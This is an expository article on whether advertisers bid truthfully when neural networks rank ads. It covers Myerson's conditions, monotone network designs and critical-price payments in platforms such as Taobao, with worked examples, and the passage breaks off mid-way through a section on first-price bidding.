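# Strategic bidding in ad auctions with learned ranking: do advertisers bid truthfully when a neural network ranks the ads?

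## How ad auctions rank and charge, and what truthful bidding means

An online platform uses an ad auction to choose which ads to show a person, in what order, and what to charge the advertisers. Search engines and shopping sites run one nearly every time someone opens a page with room for ads. Advertisers compete by bidding, but the highest bid does not always win, because the platform also considers how likely the person is to click. For years, platforms combined the bid and the likelihood of a click using a short formula. Some now use a neural network instead, which is a function with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on auction data.

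Under the old formula, an advertiser in the simplest setting provably can do no better than bid exactly what a click is worth to it. The advertiser therefore doesn't need to study its rivals, and the platform can treat each bid as the advertiser's true value for a click. Whether this still holds when a neural network ranks the ads depends on how the network uses the bid, how the platform turns scores into prices, and some facts about advertisers that have nothing to do with networks.

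### From a page view to a price

Suppose a person searches a shopping site for running shoes. The results page has a fixed number of places for ads, called slots, and many more ads that could fill them. Each candidate ad has a bid. A prediction model estimates the ad's click-through rate, the probability that this person will click on it, and often its conversion rate, the probability of a purchase. The platform computes a rank score from the bid and the predictions, sorts the ads by score, fills the slots from the top and calculates what each winner owes, all while the page loads. On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, a request involved about 400 candidate ads on average and took about five milliseconds to process, according to *Optimizing Multiple Performance Metrics with Deep GSP Auctions for E-commerce Advertising* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

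Search ads mostly use pay-per-click pricing, in which the advertiser pays only when somebody clicks. The charging rule took some years to settle. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2005), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second Price Auction*, trace it to 1997, when Overture began to rank ads by bid and charge each advertiser its own bid. That rule was unstable. Suppose there are two slots and three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot, the $10 advertiser then needs only $2.02 to stay on top, the $4 advertiser answers with $2.03, and so on. Whoever reacted fastest had the advantage, so advertisers spent money on reacting fast.

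In February 2002 Google introduced a different rule, the generalized second-price auction (GSP). It orders ads by rank score and charges each winner the lowest bid that would have kept its slot, called the critical price. Google calculated the rank score by multiplying the bid by the estimated click-through rate, because an ad that nobody clicks earns a pay-per-click platform nothing. Yahoo adopted GSP later and at first ranked ads by bid alone. According to Edelman and colleagues, these auctions brought in over 98% of Google's $3.189 billion revenue in 2004.

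An advertiser's value is what a click (or a sale, or a showing) is worth to it, and only the advertiser knows it. A shop that earns $60 on a pair of shoes and sells one pair for every twenty clicks has a value of $3 per click. An advertiser's utility from a click is its value minus the price. Its expected utility from showing the ad once is that difference times the click-through rate, as in *NGA* (2025), a recent design for choosing ads and ordinary listings together. Truthful bidding means bidding exactly one's value or, for an advertiser with a spending target, one's true maximum willingness to pay. Bid shading means bidding less than this in order to pay less.

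### A one-slot example

Two ads compete for a single slot. Ad A bids $3 per click and has a predicted click-through rate of 0.10. Ad B bids $2 and has a predicted rate of 0.12. Their scores are 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 and 2 × 0.12 = 0.24, so A wins. A pays the bid that would have matched B's score, which is 0.24 / 0.10 = $2.40 per click. If a click is worth $3 to A, it gains 60 cents per click.

Could A have done better with another bid?

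| A's bid | A's score | Winner | A's price per click | A's gain per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 0.200 | B | none | $0 |
| $2.39 | 0.239 | B | none | $0 |
| $2.41 | 0.241 | A | $2.40 | $0.60 |
| $3.00 | 0.300 | A | $2.40 | $0.60 |
| $10.00 | 1.000 | A | $2.40 | $0.60 |

A could not have done better by bidding something other than $3, because its bid decides whether it wins, while B's score and A's click rate decide the price. In the table, a bid of $10 does no harm because B bid $2. If B had bid $3, its score would have been 0.36 and A's critical price $3.60, so a bid of $10 would have won clicks at a loss of 60 cents each. A bid of $2.50 also does no harm when B bids $2. If B bids $2.25, though, A needs $2.70 to win, so a bid of $2.50 loses the auction and misses a gain of 30 cents a click. A does not know B's bid in advance, and $3 is the only bid that never does worse than another,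 whatever B bids.

B would not gain by changing its bid either. To take the slot, it would have needed to bid 0.30 / 0.12 = $2.50 per click, 50 cents more than a click is worth to it.

If the platform charges winners their own bids, as Overture did, advertisers have good reason to shade their bids below their true value. If A bids its true value of $3 per click, it pays $3 and gains nothing, while a bid of $2.41 wins the same slot and leaves a profit of 59 cents per click.

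An auction is incentive compatible if no bidder can gain by misreporting its value. In the weaker version of this property, truthful bidding is each bidder's best strategy on average, provided the others also bid truthfully. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, used this version, in which truthful reports must form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no bidder can gain by changing only its own report. In the stronger version, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, truthful bidding must be best against every possible set of rival bids. The one-slot auction above meets the stronger standard, which is more useful to an advertiser that cannot see its rivals' bids.

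The click-through rates in the example are predictions, and they may be wrong. Bad predictions can put the wrong ad in the slot without giving any advertiser a reason to misreport its value. If the true rate for A is 0.05, A gets half the clicks it expected, but it still wins at any bid above $2.40, pays $2.40 a click, and has no reason to bid anything but $3.

### Myerson's two conditions

The example works because of a general result usually named after Myerson. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use for a single slot, an auction is incentive compatible if and only if the allocation is monotone, meaning that a winner who raises its bid still wins, and the winner pays the critical price. (Computer scientists often cite a win-or-lose version, which Babaioff and Nisan (2011), in *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain*, credit to several papers from 2001 and 2002.) Losers pay nothing,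 and under that convention the critical price is the only payment rule that makes the auction incentive compatible, according to *Incentive-Compatible Diffusion Auctions* (2020).

Start with monotonicity. Suppose a peculiar score function lets A win at $2.50 and lose at $3. An advertiser with a value of $3 will then bid $2.50 if the price is any good. One might hope to repair this with a cleverer price, but no price can do it, and the proof in Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025), a set of lecture notes, makes clear why. Write x(b) for the chance of winning with bid b, and p(b) for the expected payment. Take a high value v and a low value t. If truth is best for both, then

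v·x(v) − p(v) ≥ v·x(t) − p(t)

t·x(t) − p(t) ≥ t·x(v) − p(v)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves (v − t)·(x(v) − x(t)) ≥ 0. Since v is larger than t, x(v) cannot be smaller than x(t), whatever the prices are.

Advertisers have no reason to misstate their values only if the winner pays the critical price, whatever it bid. If the price varied among winning bids, the winner would submit whichever one gave it the lowest price, as happens when winners pay their own bids. The price must therefore be the same for every winning bid, and it must equal the critical price. Suppose A needs to bid $2.40 to win. If the platform charged a flat $2.60 and A valued a click at $2.50, a truthful bid would win but lose A 10 cents a click, so A would do better to bid low enough to lose the auction. If the platform charged a flat $2.00 and A valued a click at $2.20, a truthful bid would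 lose the auction, while a bid of $2.41 would win and earn A 20 cents a click.

Brown University's notes also give the payment in a more general form, which covers auctions where a higher bid buys a better chance of a click and not just a win in place of a loss. If the lowest type of bidder pays nothing and gets nothing, the expected payment is

p(v) = v·x(v) − ∫ x(z) dz, with z running from the lowest possible value up to v.

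A's chance of a click, x, is 0 for bids below $2.40 and 0.10 above. Then p(3) = 0.30 − 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.24 per showing, or $2.40 per click, as before. The integral, here 0.10 × 0.60, is the part of the benefit that the bidder keeps. It has to grow at exactly the right rate as the bid rises, or some bidder will prefer to bid as if a click were worth a different amount to them.

Myerson proved the result for a seller with one object and for risk-neutral bidders who care about value minus payment and whose values are statistically independent. The dominant-strategy version does not require independence. Neither of the result's conditions requires a particular formula for the score. Bid times click rate satisfies monotonicity because it increases with the bid, but many other functions do too, and a neural network could in principle be one of them.

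### Why a network replaced the formula

The product of bid and click rate estimates how much money an ad will bring in if the platform shows it once. A shopping site also wants people to find what they came for, and advertisers to make sales so that they keep buying ads. These aims conflict. Zhang and colleagues point out that ranking purely for revenue can favour ads with high bids that few people click. The weight given to each aim also changes over time. Their platform might stress clicks and revenue in ordinary weeks and sales during shopping festivals. In *NGA*, the auction's objective likewise combines revenue and order volume.

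A small example in Zhang and colleagues shows how changing the ranking score can raise both clicks and revenue. Three ads compete for two slots, with bids of 10, 2.4 and 1.3 and click rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Ranking by bid times click rate selects the first two ads, for a combined click rate of 0.3 and revenue of 0.87. A score that raises the bid to the power 0.4 and the click rate to the power 0.7 selects the first and third instead. The combined click rate rises to 0.4 and revenue, by the paper's own pricing, to about 1.33. But the calculation assumes that all bids stay the same, even though the first advertiser's price per click nearly doubles, from 4.80 to 9.54.

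That score was written by hand. A learned rank function is a rank score computed by a neural network trained on auction data. Its inputs are the bid and many other features, such as the predicted rates, the product's price, the shopper's profile and the advertiser's budget. On 1 August 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested theirs against a conventional GSP on 1% of Taobao's traffic. Trained for revenue alone, it raised revenue per thousand ads shown by 5.2% and cut the value of goods sold by 2.0%. Trained for revenue and clicks, it raised the click-through rate by 12.8% and lowered revenue by 0.3%. Trained for revenue and sales value, it raised the value of goods sold by 38.7% with almost no loss of revenue. The test lasted only one day, so it reveals little about how advertisers would bid once they noticed the change.

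Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six kinds of factor behind an ad's score, including the bid, the quality of the ad and its landing page, and the context of the search, but it doesn't give a formula. When ads are ranked by bid times click rate, an advertiser who knows the inputs can check its price by hand, which it can't do when a neural network ranks them. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* that classical auctions make the link between rules and incentives explicit, while learned ones hide it inside the model.

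### The argument for truthful bidding under a learned score

Under certain conditions, Myerson's theorem can apply even when ads are ranked by a learned function whose scores nobody can interpret. The full argument for bidding one's value in such an auction needs five premises.

1. *A higher bid never lowers the advertiser's score, by any route.* The bid may reach the ranking through more than one door. *LERA* (2026), a design for placing ads in chatbot answers, has a proof of incentive compatibility that assumes the relevance scores do not depend on the bid except through the bid-weighted ranking. In *Bidding-Aware Retrieval for Multi-Stage Consistency in Online Advertising* (2025) the bid also enters an earlier stage, which draws up the shortlist of ads, and there the training merely nudges the model towards higher scores for higher bids. If a network reads all the ads at once, A's bid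 may move B's score as well, and then it is A's place, and not just its score, that must never get worse.

2. *The winner pays the critical price.* Where an ad has to pass two stages, this means the larger of two amounts. If $2.10 gets A onto the shortlist and $2.40 wins the final ranking, A should pay $2.40; if the shortlist takes $2.60, it should pay $2.60. *LERA* sets its price this way. In Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* the rule is that advertisers pay only what they need to clear the thresholds and beat the ad below, but the same page warns that an ad far ahead of its rival may pay more "for the benefit of the increased certainty of winning". This need not break the premise, since the integral formula also charges more when a higher bid buys a better chance. Without the numbers, an outsider cannot check. And Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*, on ads that run on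 other websites, tells advertisers that they will pay "up to the value delivered", which does not sound much like a critical price.

3. *The advertiser's goal and the number of slots are those the theorem assumes.* The one-slot theorem is about a utility maximizer, an advertiser who wants the largest gap between value received and money paid. With several slots, GSP can reward shading even with a perfectly monotone score, as Edelman and colleagues showed. Other advertisers are value maximizers, who want as much value as they can get within a limit on price or return. *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (2016) derives truthfulness conditions for one such type: a monotone allocation again, and a price equal to the lowest report that gets the same allocation. For one slot that is the critical price once more, so the two kinds of advertiser part company only when there are more slots to choose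 from.

4. *Today's bid does not change later auctions.* The theorem covers one auction, and an advertiser takes part in thousands. On Taobao, Zhang and colleagues updated the ranking model every 15 minutes using fresh auction logs. If a high bid now teaches the system to charge more later, the best bid now may be lower than the value.

5. *The advertiser sets the bid itself.* Many advertisers instead give a budget or a target to an auto-bidder, software (usually the platform's own) that picks the bids for them. Google ranks display ads by campaign targets, budget and quality score. An advertiser in that position has no bid to be truthful about, and the useful question is whether it should report its real target.

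If all five conditions hold, bidding one's value is at least as good as any other bid, in every auction and against any rivals, even when a neural network ranks the ads. If one fails, the proof no longer applies, but truthful bidding may still be nearly optimal. For example, a score that dips slightly at bids nobody would ever place does not hurt an advertiser. When a condition fails, we therefore have to measure how much a bidder could gain by not bidding truthfully.

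Even when every premise holds, the argument only establishes which bid is best, and advertisers may bid something else. In 2005, Edelman and colleagues gave as one reason for search engines not moving to a fully truthful auction that bidders "might be slow to stop shading their bids". They cited 1987 laboratory work by Kagel, Harstad and Levin, in which people behaved differently in two auction formats that in theory call for the same behaviour. An advertiser may shade its bids out of habit, or because it does not believe the platform's account of its own prices. Finding out whether advertisers do this requires looking at real bids.

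## Whether a higher bid always raises a learned score

Bid times click rate always rises with the bid, but a neural network's score may fall when the bid rises. Suppose a learned rank function gives one ad the scores below, and the only competing ad has a score of 4.8.

| Bid | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5.0 | wins |
| $7 | 4.6 | loses |
| $8 | 5.2 | wins |

If a click is worth $7 to the advertiser, the truthful bid of $7 loses. A bid of $6 wins and leaves at least $1 of profit per click if the platform charges no more than the bid. A bid of $8 also wins, but the price might be more than $7.

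This dip affects who wins only because the rival's score is between 4.6 and 5.0. All three bids would beat a rival at 4.0 and lose to one at 5.5. The advertiser also has to find the dip, which isn't easy when it can't see the score function and each auction is a little different.

Training a network for revenue or clicks does not by itself prevent a higher bid from lowering an ad's score. If the high bidders in the training data happened to have ads that few people clicked, the network might learn to score ads lower when their bids are higher. The two main ways to prevent this are to penalize such drops during training and to use a network whose score cannot fall as the bid rises.

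### Penalizing dips during training

Deep GSP, the auction that Zhang and colleagues tested on Taobao, uses a penalty. Its score is

r = b × π(b, x)

where b is the bid, x stands for the ad's other features and π is the output of a neural network. The multiplier π does the job that the click rate did in the old formula, except that it can change with the bid. By the product rule, the slope of the score is π + b · ∂π/∂b. Training adds up the following penalty over all the ads:

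L_mono = Σ max(0, −(π + b · ∂π/∂b))

If an ad's score is falling at its current bid, the ad adds the steepness of the fall to the penalty; otherwise it adds nothing. In the example above, the score drops by 0.4 between $6 and $7, so an ad bidding in that range would add about 0.4, while an ad bidding between $7 and $8 would add nothing. The multiplier may fall as the bid rises, as long as it falls by a smaller proportion than the bid rises. Between $7 and $8, it falls from 0.657 to 0.650, and the score still goes up.

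The rest of the training is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because nobody knows in advance which scores will produce the best mix of revenue, clicks and sales. The program receives one ad's bid and features and outputs a score. The platform runs the auction with these scores and computes a reward as a weighted sum of the results. Every ad in the auction shares this reward, whether it won or not. The reward drops sharply if an advertiser's utility falls too far below its level under the previous auction.

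Two networks take part. The critic estimates the reward that a given score will bring, and can learn much of this beforehand from old auction logs. The actor is the rank function itself. For each ad, training tries to make this quantity small:

−Q + γ · L_mono

Here Q is the critic's estimate of the reward and γ sets the weight of the penalty. If a dip raises the expected reward by more than it raises the weighted penalty, the objective is higher with the dip than without it, so training may leave it in place.

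To see how often scores still fell as bids rose, Zhang and colleagues trained on 5 million logged records from 4 July 2020 and tested on 870,000 from the next day. For each test ad, they generated a range of bids, held all other features fixed and computed the scores. They measured Spearman's rank correlation between bids and scores, which is +1 if every higher bid gets a higher score. The average was 0.991 when they trained for revenue alone and 0.960 when they trained for revenue and clicks equally. Four other mixtures of goals gave averages between 0.972 and 0.982.

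These numbers are high, but they don't measure how likely an advertiser is to lose by bidding truthfully. With ten test bids, swapping the scores of two neighbouring bids lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.988, however close those scores are. An average of 0.960 could mean that most ads have a few tiny reversals, or that 96% of ads have scores that always rise with the bid and the other 4% have scores unrelated to their bids. The correlation also doesn't reflect where the rivals' scores lie.

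Zhang and colleagues also plotted the score against the bid for a few test ads. They found that some minor dips remained "far away" from the bids advertisers had placed, and suggest that the network generalizes poorly to situations outside its training data. This is likely, because the penalty measures the slope only at the bids in that data. If the bids for similar ads are all around $6, the penalty does not measure the slope at $12.

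This is somewhat reassuring for an advertiser that already bids its value, because its score probably rises with its bid around the current level. The plots are less reassuring about large changes, such as halving a bid. Any of the platform's frequent model updates could also move the dips.

### Building the rise into the network

Zhang and colleagues knew that some networks cannot dip at all. They avoided them because of the extra computation, and because a penalty can be added to whatever model a platform already runs. Later in 2021, an overlapping team at Alibaba put a network of the no-dip kind into service on Taobao. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Auction*, call their system Deep Neural Auction, or DNA. Its score is

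r = min over q of [ max over z of ( e^(w_qz) · b + w′_qz · x′ + α_qz ) ]

Each expression in the round brackets is a straight line in the bid b, with slope e^(w_qz), which is positive whatever value w_qz takes in training. The lines are grouped, with q indexing the groups and z the lines within each group. The network takes the largest value in each group, then the smallest of these maxima. The weights w′ on the other features x′ can be positive or negative, and α is a constant.

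A small version has two groups of two lines. Group 1 contains 0.5b + 1 and 0.2b + 3, and group 2 contains 0.1b + 4 and 0.3b + 2.

| Bid | Largest in group 1 | Largest in group 2 | Score (the smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| $7 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| $8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Different lines set the score at different bids, so the score can rise faster at some bids than at others. But it can't fall as the bid rises, because the largest of several rising lines also rises, and so does the smallest of several rising curves. DNA had 5 groups of 20 lines. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that large enough networks of this kind can approximate any function that rises with the chosen input. The same lines also give a formula for the price.

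DNA's training differs from Deep GSP's as well. Sorting is awkward for a network to learn through, because a slight change in a score usually leaves the order as it was and occasionally makes an ad jump a whole place. Training needs to know how the results change when a weight changes a little, and sorting mostly gives the answer zero. Deep GSP got round this by treating the auction as an outside environment to experiment on. Liu and colleagues instead replaced the sort with a smooth approximation called NeuralSort. For N ads with scores r₁ to r_N, ad i gets the following number for place k:

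c_k(i) = (N + 1 − 2k) · r_i − Σ_j |r_i − r_j|

The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities after they are divided by a "temperature" τ. If two ads score 5.0 and 4.8, the higher-scoring ad gets first place with a probability of 55% at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.1, and almost 100% at τ = 0.01. During training, the system uses these probabilities to calculate expected revenue, clicks and sales, and adjusts the weights to improve them. On the live site τ is zero, so the system simply sorts the ads by score. The smoothing therefore affects the weights that training produces, but it cannot make a higher bid lower the score.

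Liu and colleagues compared DNA with Deep GSP on 1% of Taobao's traffic from 25 January to 8 February 2021, about a billion auctions. They tuned both systems to bring in the same revenue as an older score, a weighted sum of expected revenue and other predictions. Compared with the older score, DNA raised the click-through rate by 11.6% and the conversion rate by 31.3%, while Deep GSP raised each by 6.4%. DNA took about six milliseconds per request, so its computation was manageable. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the no-dip rule, because DNA also had the new training method and some information about the competing ads.

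With the min-max network, an advertiser can rely on a higher bid raising its score as long as nothing but the bid changes. This holds at every bid and after every model update. If the model is trained with a penalty instead, the advertiser has only test results for certain bids and one version of the model.

### When a bid also moves the rivals' scores

In Deep GSP and DNA, the only bid in the formula for an ad's score is that ad's own. A platform that wants more revenue may prefer to use all the bids in every score, because when bidders' values are correlated, one bidder's bid can reveal something about what another would pay. For example, if several sellers of winter coats bid high on a cold day, the remaining seller probably values the slot highly too.

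If B's score also depends on A's bid, A can raise its own score by bidding more and still lose the slot. For example, if A raises its bid from $3 to $4, its score might rise from 5.0 to 5.3 while B's rises from 4.9 to 5.4.

In work presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Huo, Zheng and Wu, in *Learning Optimal Auctions with Correlated Value Distributions*, rule this out with two conditions on the slopes. A bidder's score must never fall when its own bid rises, and must never rise when somebody else's bid rises. They build both into a min-max network for a single item:

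r_i = min over z of [ max over q of ( e^(α_zq) · b_i − ReLU(γ_zq) · b₋ᵢ + β_zq ) ]

b₋ᵢ stands for the rivals' bids. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the rivals' bids can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. When A raises its bid, A's score goes up and no other score does, so A cannot drop in the ranking.

The conditions are stricter than necessary, because only the allocation has to be monotone. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) point out in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* that a winner's score may even fall when the winner bids more, as long as it is still the highest.

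They give an example in which the stricter conditions reduce revenue by about a third. Bidder 1 values the item at either 1 or 0.5, with equal probability. Bidder 2 values it at 0 when bidder 1's value is 1, and at some tiny amount when bidder 1's value is 0.5, so bidder 2's bid reveals how much bidder 1 would pay. The best auction offers the item to bidder 1 for 1 when bidder 2 bids 0, and for 0.5 when bidder 2 bids the tiny amount. Its average revenue is 0.75. Under the slope conditions, a higher bid from bidder 2 cannot make it easier for bidder 1 to win, so bidder 1's price cannot drop from 1 to 0.5. The best average revenue is then about 0.5.

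Guo and colleagues therefore leave the network unrestricted and check afterwards whether it is monotone. They use small networks built from straight-line pieces so that mixed-integer programming, an exact search method, can give a definite answer. For each bidder and every other possible outcome, the program searches all combinations of bids for the largest gap between a bid that wins and a higher bid that loses. If every gap is zero, the network is monotone. With five bidders, this takes 25 searches.

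On the hardest of the randomly generated five-bidder cases, 4 of 10 trained networks failed the check because they were not monotone. When a network fails, Guo and colleagues retrain it with the failing bids as extra examples, or start over. As a last resort, they repair the auction by finding the highest bid at which the apparent winner would lose and making that bid the winner's minimum price.

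The repair also works on the example at the start of this section. If the score rises in a straight line between $7 and $8, it passes the rival's score of 4.8 at about $7.33, so the advertiser must pay at least that much to win. A bid of $6 no longer wins, and a bid of $8 wins but costs more than the $7 a click is worth. The advertiser can no longer gain by misreporting. The seller is worse off, since the item goes unsold when the bid is $6.

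On ten random five-bidder cases, the checked networks earned on average 0.87% less than an upper bound on revenue, and an ordinary second-price auction with a minimum price earned 2.4% less than the bound. Min-max networks that obeyed the slope conditions earned 3.4% less than the bound with Guo and colleagues' training method and 18% less with the usual one. But Huo and colleagues found that their network matched the revenue of a learned auction without those conditions. The two teams used different distributions of values and different training, so how much the slope conditions reduce revenue in practice remains unsettled.

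Exact checking is also slow. Guo and colleagues needed between 21 and 100 minutes per auction design for somewhat larger networks with five bidders. A platform like Taobao, with hundreds of ads per request and a new model every 15 minutes, could not check each version this way.

Even if a higher bid moves an ad to a higher slot, the ad may get fewer clicks. On a social media feed, the ordinary posts around an ad affect how many people click on it. In *MIRT*, Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues (2026) describe an ad for outdoor equipment that sits just below a friend's hiking post and gets many clicks. When the advertiser raises its bid, the ad moves to a higher slot away from that post and gets fewer clicks.

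In their standard model, the post directly above an ad multiplies the ad's click rate by 1 + 0.5s, where s measures how similar the post is to the ad. Suppose the lower slot has a basic click rate of 6% and the hiking post above it has a similarity of 0.8. The ad's click rate there is 6% × 1.4 = 8.4%. If the top slot has a basic rate of 8% and nothing relevant above it, a higher bid that moves the ad to the top slot lowers its click rate to 8%. Here it is the expected number of clicks that has to rise with the bid.

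Elahi and colleagues solve this by keeping the bids out of the network altogether. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, draws up a list of possible feeds without using any bids. The platform then looks at the bids and picks the feed with the greatest total value. Write q(x) for A's click rate in feed x, and R(x) for the value of everything else in it. If A's bid b leads to feed x and a higher bid b′ leads to feed x′, then

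b·q(x) + R(x) ≥ b·q(x′) + R(x′)

b′·q(x′) + R(x′) ≥ b′·q(x) + R(x)

Adding these gives (b′ − b)·(q(x′) − q(x)) ≥ 0, so the higher bid cannot reduce A's clicks. The same step proves that monotonicity is necessary in Myerson's theorem. The argument works only if both feeds are on the list at both bids, so the list must not depend on the bids.

In simulations, this design produced more total value than earlier learned auctions for feeds, including *NGA*. In those earlier auctions, an advertiser could gain more than 10% of its utility by misreporting. That figure reflects both imperfect prices and imperfect ranking.

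### Bids that enter through other features

A min-max network guarantees that the score rises when the bid rises and every other input stays the same. But some of the other inputs may depend on the bid. The total effect of a bid on the ad's own score is

dr/db = ∂r/∂b + Σ_k (∂r/∂x_k) · (dx_k/db)

The first term is the direct effect, which DNA's positive weights keep above zero. The sum covers the indirect effects, one for each feature x_k that changes with the bid, and the network does not restrict their sign.

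Suppose a platform tries to catch mistyped bids by giving the network the ratio of the current bid to the ad's usual bid. The usual bid is $2, so an extra dollar raises the ratio by 0.5. If the direct effect of the bid on the score is +0.30 per dollar and the weight on the ratio is −0.8, the total effect of an extra dollar is 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.10. The score falls as the bid rises, even though the network is monotone in the input labelled "bid".

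DNA includes a context encoder, a small network that condenses the features of the competing ads into 16 numbers and attaches them to each ad. Liu and colleagues added it because the same ad can win one auction and lose the next against different rivals, so its own features alone give the network contradictory training examples. They deliberately left bids out of the encoder because if A's bid went into the summary attached to B, it would change B's score, in either direction, and A could lose its place by bidding more. Without bids, though, the summary lacks what is probably the most useful fact about a competitor.

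Liu and colleagues concede that some hand-made features in their system may depend on the bids in complex ways. They judge the effect to be "quite small" from their own data, but they don't give a figure for it, and they leave a strictly incentive-compatible version to future work. Their proof therefore covers DNA's score function only with its other inputs held fixed. For the full system that ran on Taobao, advertisers have to rely on the designers' judgment and tests.

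The monotonicity test in Deep GSP has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues changed the bid and held all the other features fixed, so they measured only the direct effect. Measuring the total effect would require recomputing every feature after each change of bid. A platform could avoid the problem by computing the features from data that the advertiser's current bid does not affect.

Some designs deliberately use several inputs related to bidding. *Bidding-Aware Retrieval for Multi-Stage Consistency in Online Advertising* uses a limit on the bid and the share of the advertiser's budget that is left. For each training example, the method makes a copy in which it either redraws the budget share at random between 0 and 1 or multiplies the bid limit by a random number between 0 and 2. It then trains the model to move the score in the same direction as the changed input. But the method changes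 only one input at a time, while in practice a higher bid also tends to use up the budget faster. Even if the score rises with each input separately, a higher bid could still lower the score overall by reducing the budget that is left.

The proof for *LERA* assumes that relevance scores do not depend on the bid, which is fairly plausible. A language model produces the final scores from the user's question and the descriptions of the shortlisted products, and this text does not include bids. Bids do help decide which products are shortlisted. But once A is on the shortlist, raising its bid further does not change which rivals join it, because the other places still go to the strongest ones.

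The assumption could still fail if the platform listed the products in order of their first-round scores. A higher bid would then move A up the list, and language models can be sensitive to the order of options. The experiments in *LERA* can't show whether this happens, because every advertiser's bid was 1.

### The learned shortlist

Many platforms have too many ads to run their best model on all of them. They first use a quick, rough model to choose a shortlist, then rank the shortlist with the accurate one. If a higher bid can remove an ad from the shortlist, a monotone final ranking does not help the advertiser.

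Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) state in *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* that, with everyone else's bids fixed, each ad must have a threshold bid above which the first stage always shortlists it and below which it never does. The usual first stage meets this condition automatically because it ranks ads by the bid times a rough click rate.

Wang and colleagues replaced the usual shortlisting method with a neural network because the usual method drops ads with a low rough estimate, even when the accurate model would have given them a high one. Their network takes the bid as an input and estimates how likely an ad is to finish among the top ads in the final ranking. It learns from examples in which the accurate model has already ranked all the ads. In logs from a large shopping platform, the learned shortlist captured 82.4% of the value that the top five ads would have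 had if the accurate model had ranked everything, compared with 78.1% for the usual shortlist.

Nothing in the network forces its score to rise with the bid, although it could learn this pattern from its training labels, which are the bid multiplied by the accurate click rate. To test whether it had, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 auctions and changed one ad's bid at a time, multiplying it by 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0 while keeping all other features and bids the same. An ad passed if it made the shortlist at every multiple above some point and at none below, or if it never made the shortlist. They repeated the experiment 20 times, on the platform's logs and on two simulated markets built from Amazon book reviews.

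| First-stage method | Failures per 100,000 tests, platform logs | Failures per 100,000 tests, simulated markets |
|---|---|---|
| Bid × rough click rate | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Network that predicts bid × click rate | 4.63 | 10.4 and 0 |
| Network that predicts a top finish | 1.40 | 0 and 0 |

The last row comes to about 10 failures in 700,000 tests on the platform's logs. The standard deviation of the failure rate across the 20 runs was 2.34 per 100,000, larger than the average, so some trained networks failed noticeably more often than others.

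The failure rate would be higher among only the ads with a real chance of being shown. Each of these auctions had 700 ads and 30 places on the shortlist, so many ads presumably would not get on even at twice their bid, and those ads pass automatically. If all 10 failures had occurred among the 30,000 ads that made the shortlists, the rate would be about 1 in 3,000, which is still small.

This test is more useful to an advertiser than a correlation between bids and scores, because it counts a dip only if the ad loses its place on the shortlist. It would miss a dip that fits between two of the multiples, such as one at 1.1 times the bid. It also leaves out the indirect effects, since the other features stayed fixed. And it measures only whether the ad made the shortlist, not its final position. If the first stage used everybody's bids to score each ad, a higher bid from A could change which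 rivals joined it on the shortlist, and A could pass this test and still end up in a lower slot.

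## How the price is computed, and when it pays to bid below value

An advertiser may gain by bidding less than its value if the platform charges anything other than the critical price, even if a higher bid always improves the ad's place. With the old formula, the platform finds the critical price by dividing the next ad's score by the winner's click rate. With a learned score, it has to find the bid at which the network would have given the winner the next ad's score, and do so within a few milliseconds. Designers have therefore looked for faster calculations. Some give exactly the critical price, while others give a price that changes with the winner's own bid.

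### How fast the payment should rise with the bid

Let x(b) be the number of clicks an advertiser can expect with bid b, and P(b) its expected payment, both averaged over what the rivals might bid. If a click is worth v, its expected utility is

U(b) = v·x(b) − P(b)

A slightly higher bid changes this by v·x′(b) − P′(b) for each unit added to the bid. A truthful bid is therefore locally optimal when

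P′(v) = v·x′(v)

If P′(v) is larger than v·x′(v), the last cent of the bid raises the advertiser's payment by more than the extra clicks are worth, so the advertiser gains by bidding slightly below its value. If P′(v) is smaller, it gains by bidding slightly above its value.

This condition compares the truthful bid only with nearby bids. If P′(b) = b·x′(b) at every bid b, the slope of the utility is (v − b)·x′(b). As long as x never falls as the bid rises, this slope is never negative below v and never positive above it, so no other bid gives higher utility than v. Myerson's integral formula meets the condition at every bid, because differentiating b·x(b) − ∫x with respect to b gives b·x′(b) + x(b) − x(b) = b·x′(b).

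Suppose a single rival is equally likely to bid any amount from $0 to $4, and the winner always gets a click. A bid of b wins with probability b/4, so x′ = 1/4. Under the condition, the expected payment of an advertiser with a value of $3 should rise at a rate of 75 cents per extra dollar bid when the advertiser bids $3.

| Rule | Expected payment P(b) | P′(3) | Best bid | Expected utility at $3 | Expected utility at the best bid |
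|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays the rival's bid | b²/8 | $0.75 | $3.00 | $1.125 | $1.125 |
| Winner pays its own bid | b²/4 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $0 | $0.5625 |

The second rule is a first-price auction. A higher bid there costs the advertiser twice, since it wins more often and also pays more in the auctions it would have won anyway. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), a survey, gives the best bid for any distribution of rival bids as the solution of

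b + G(b)/g(b) = v

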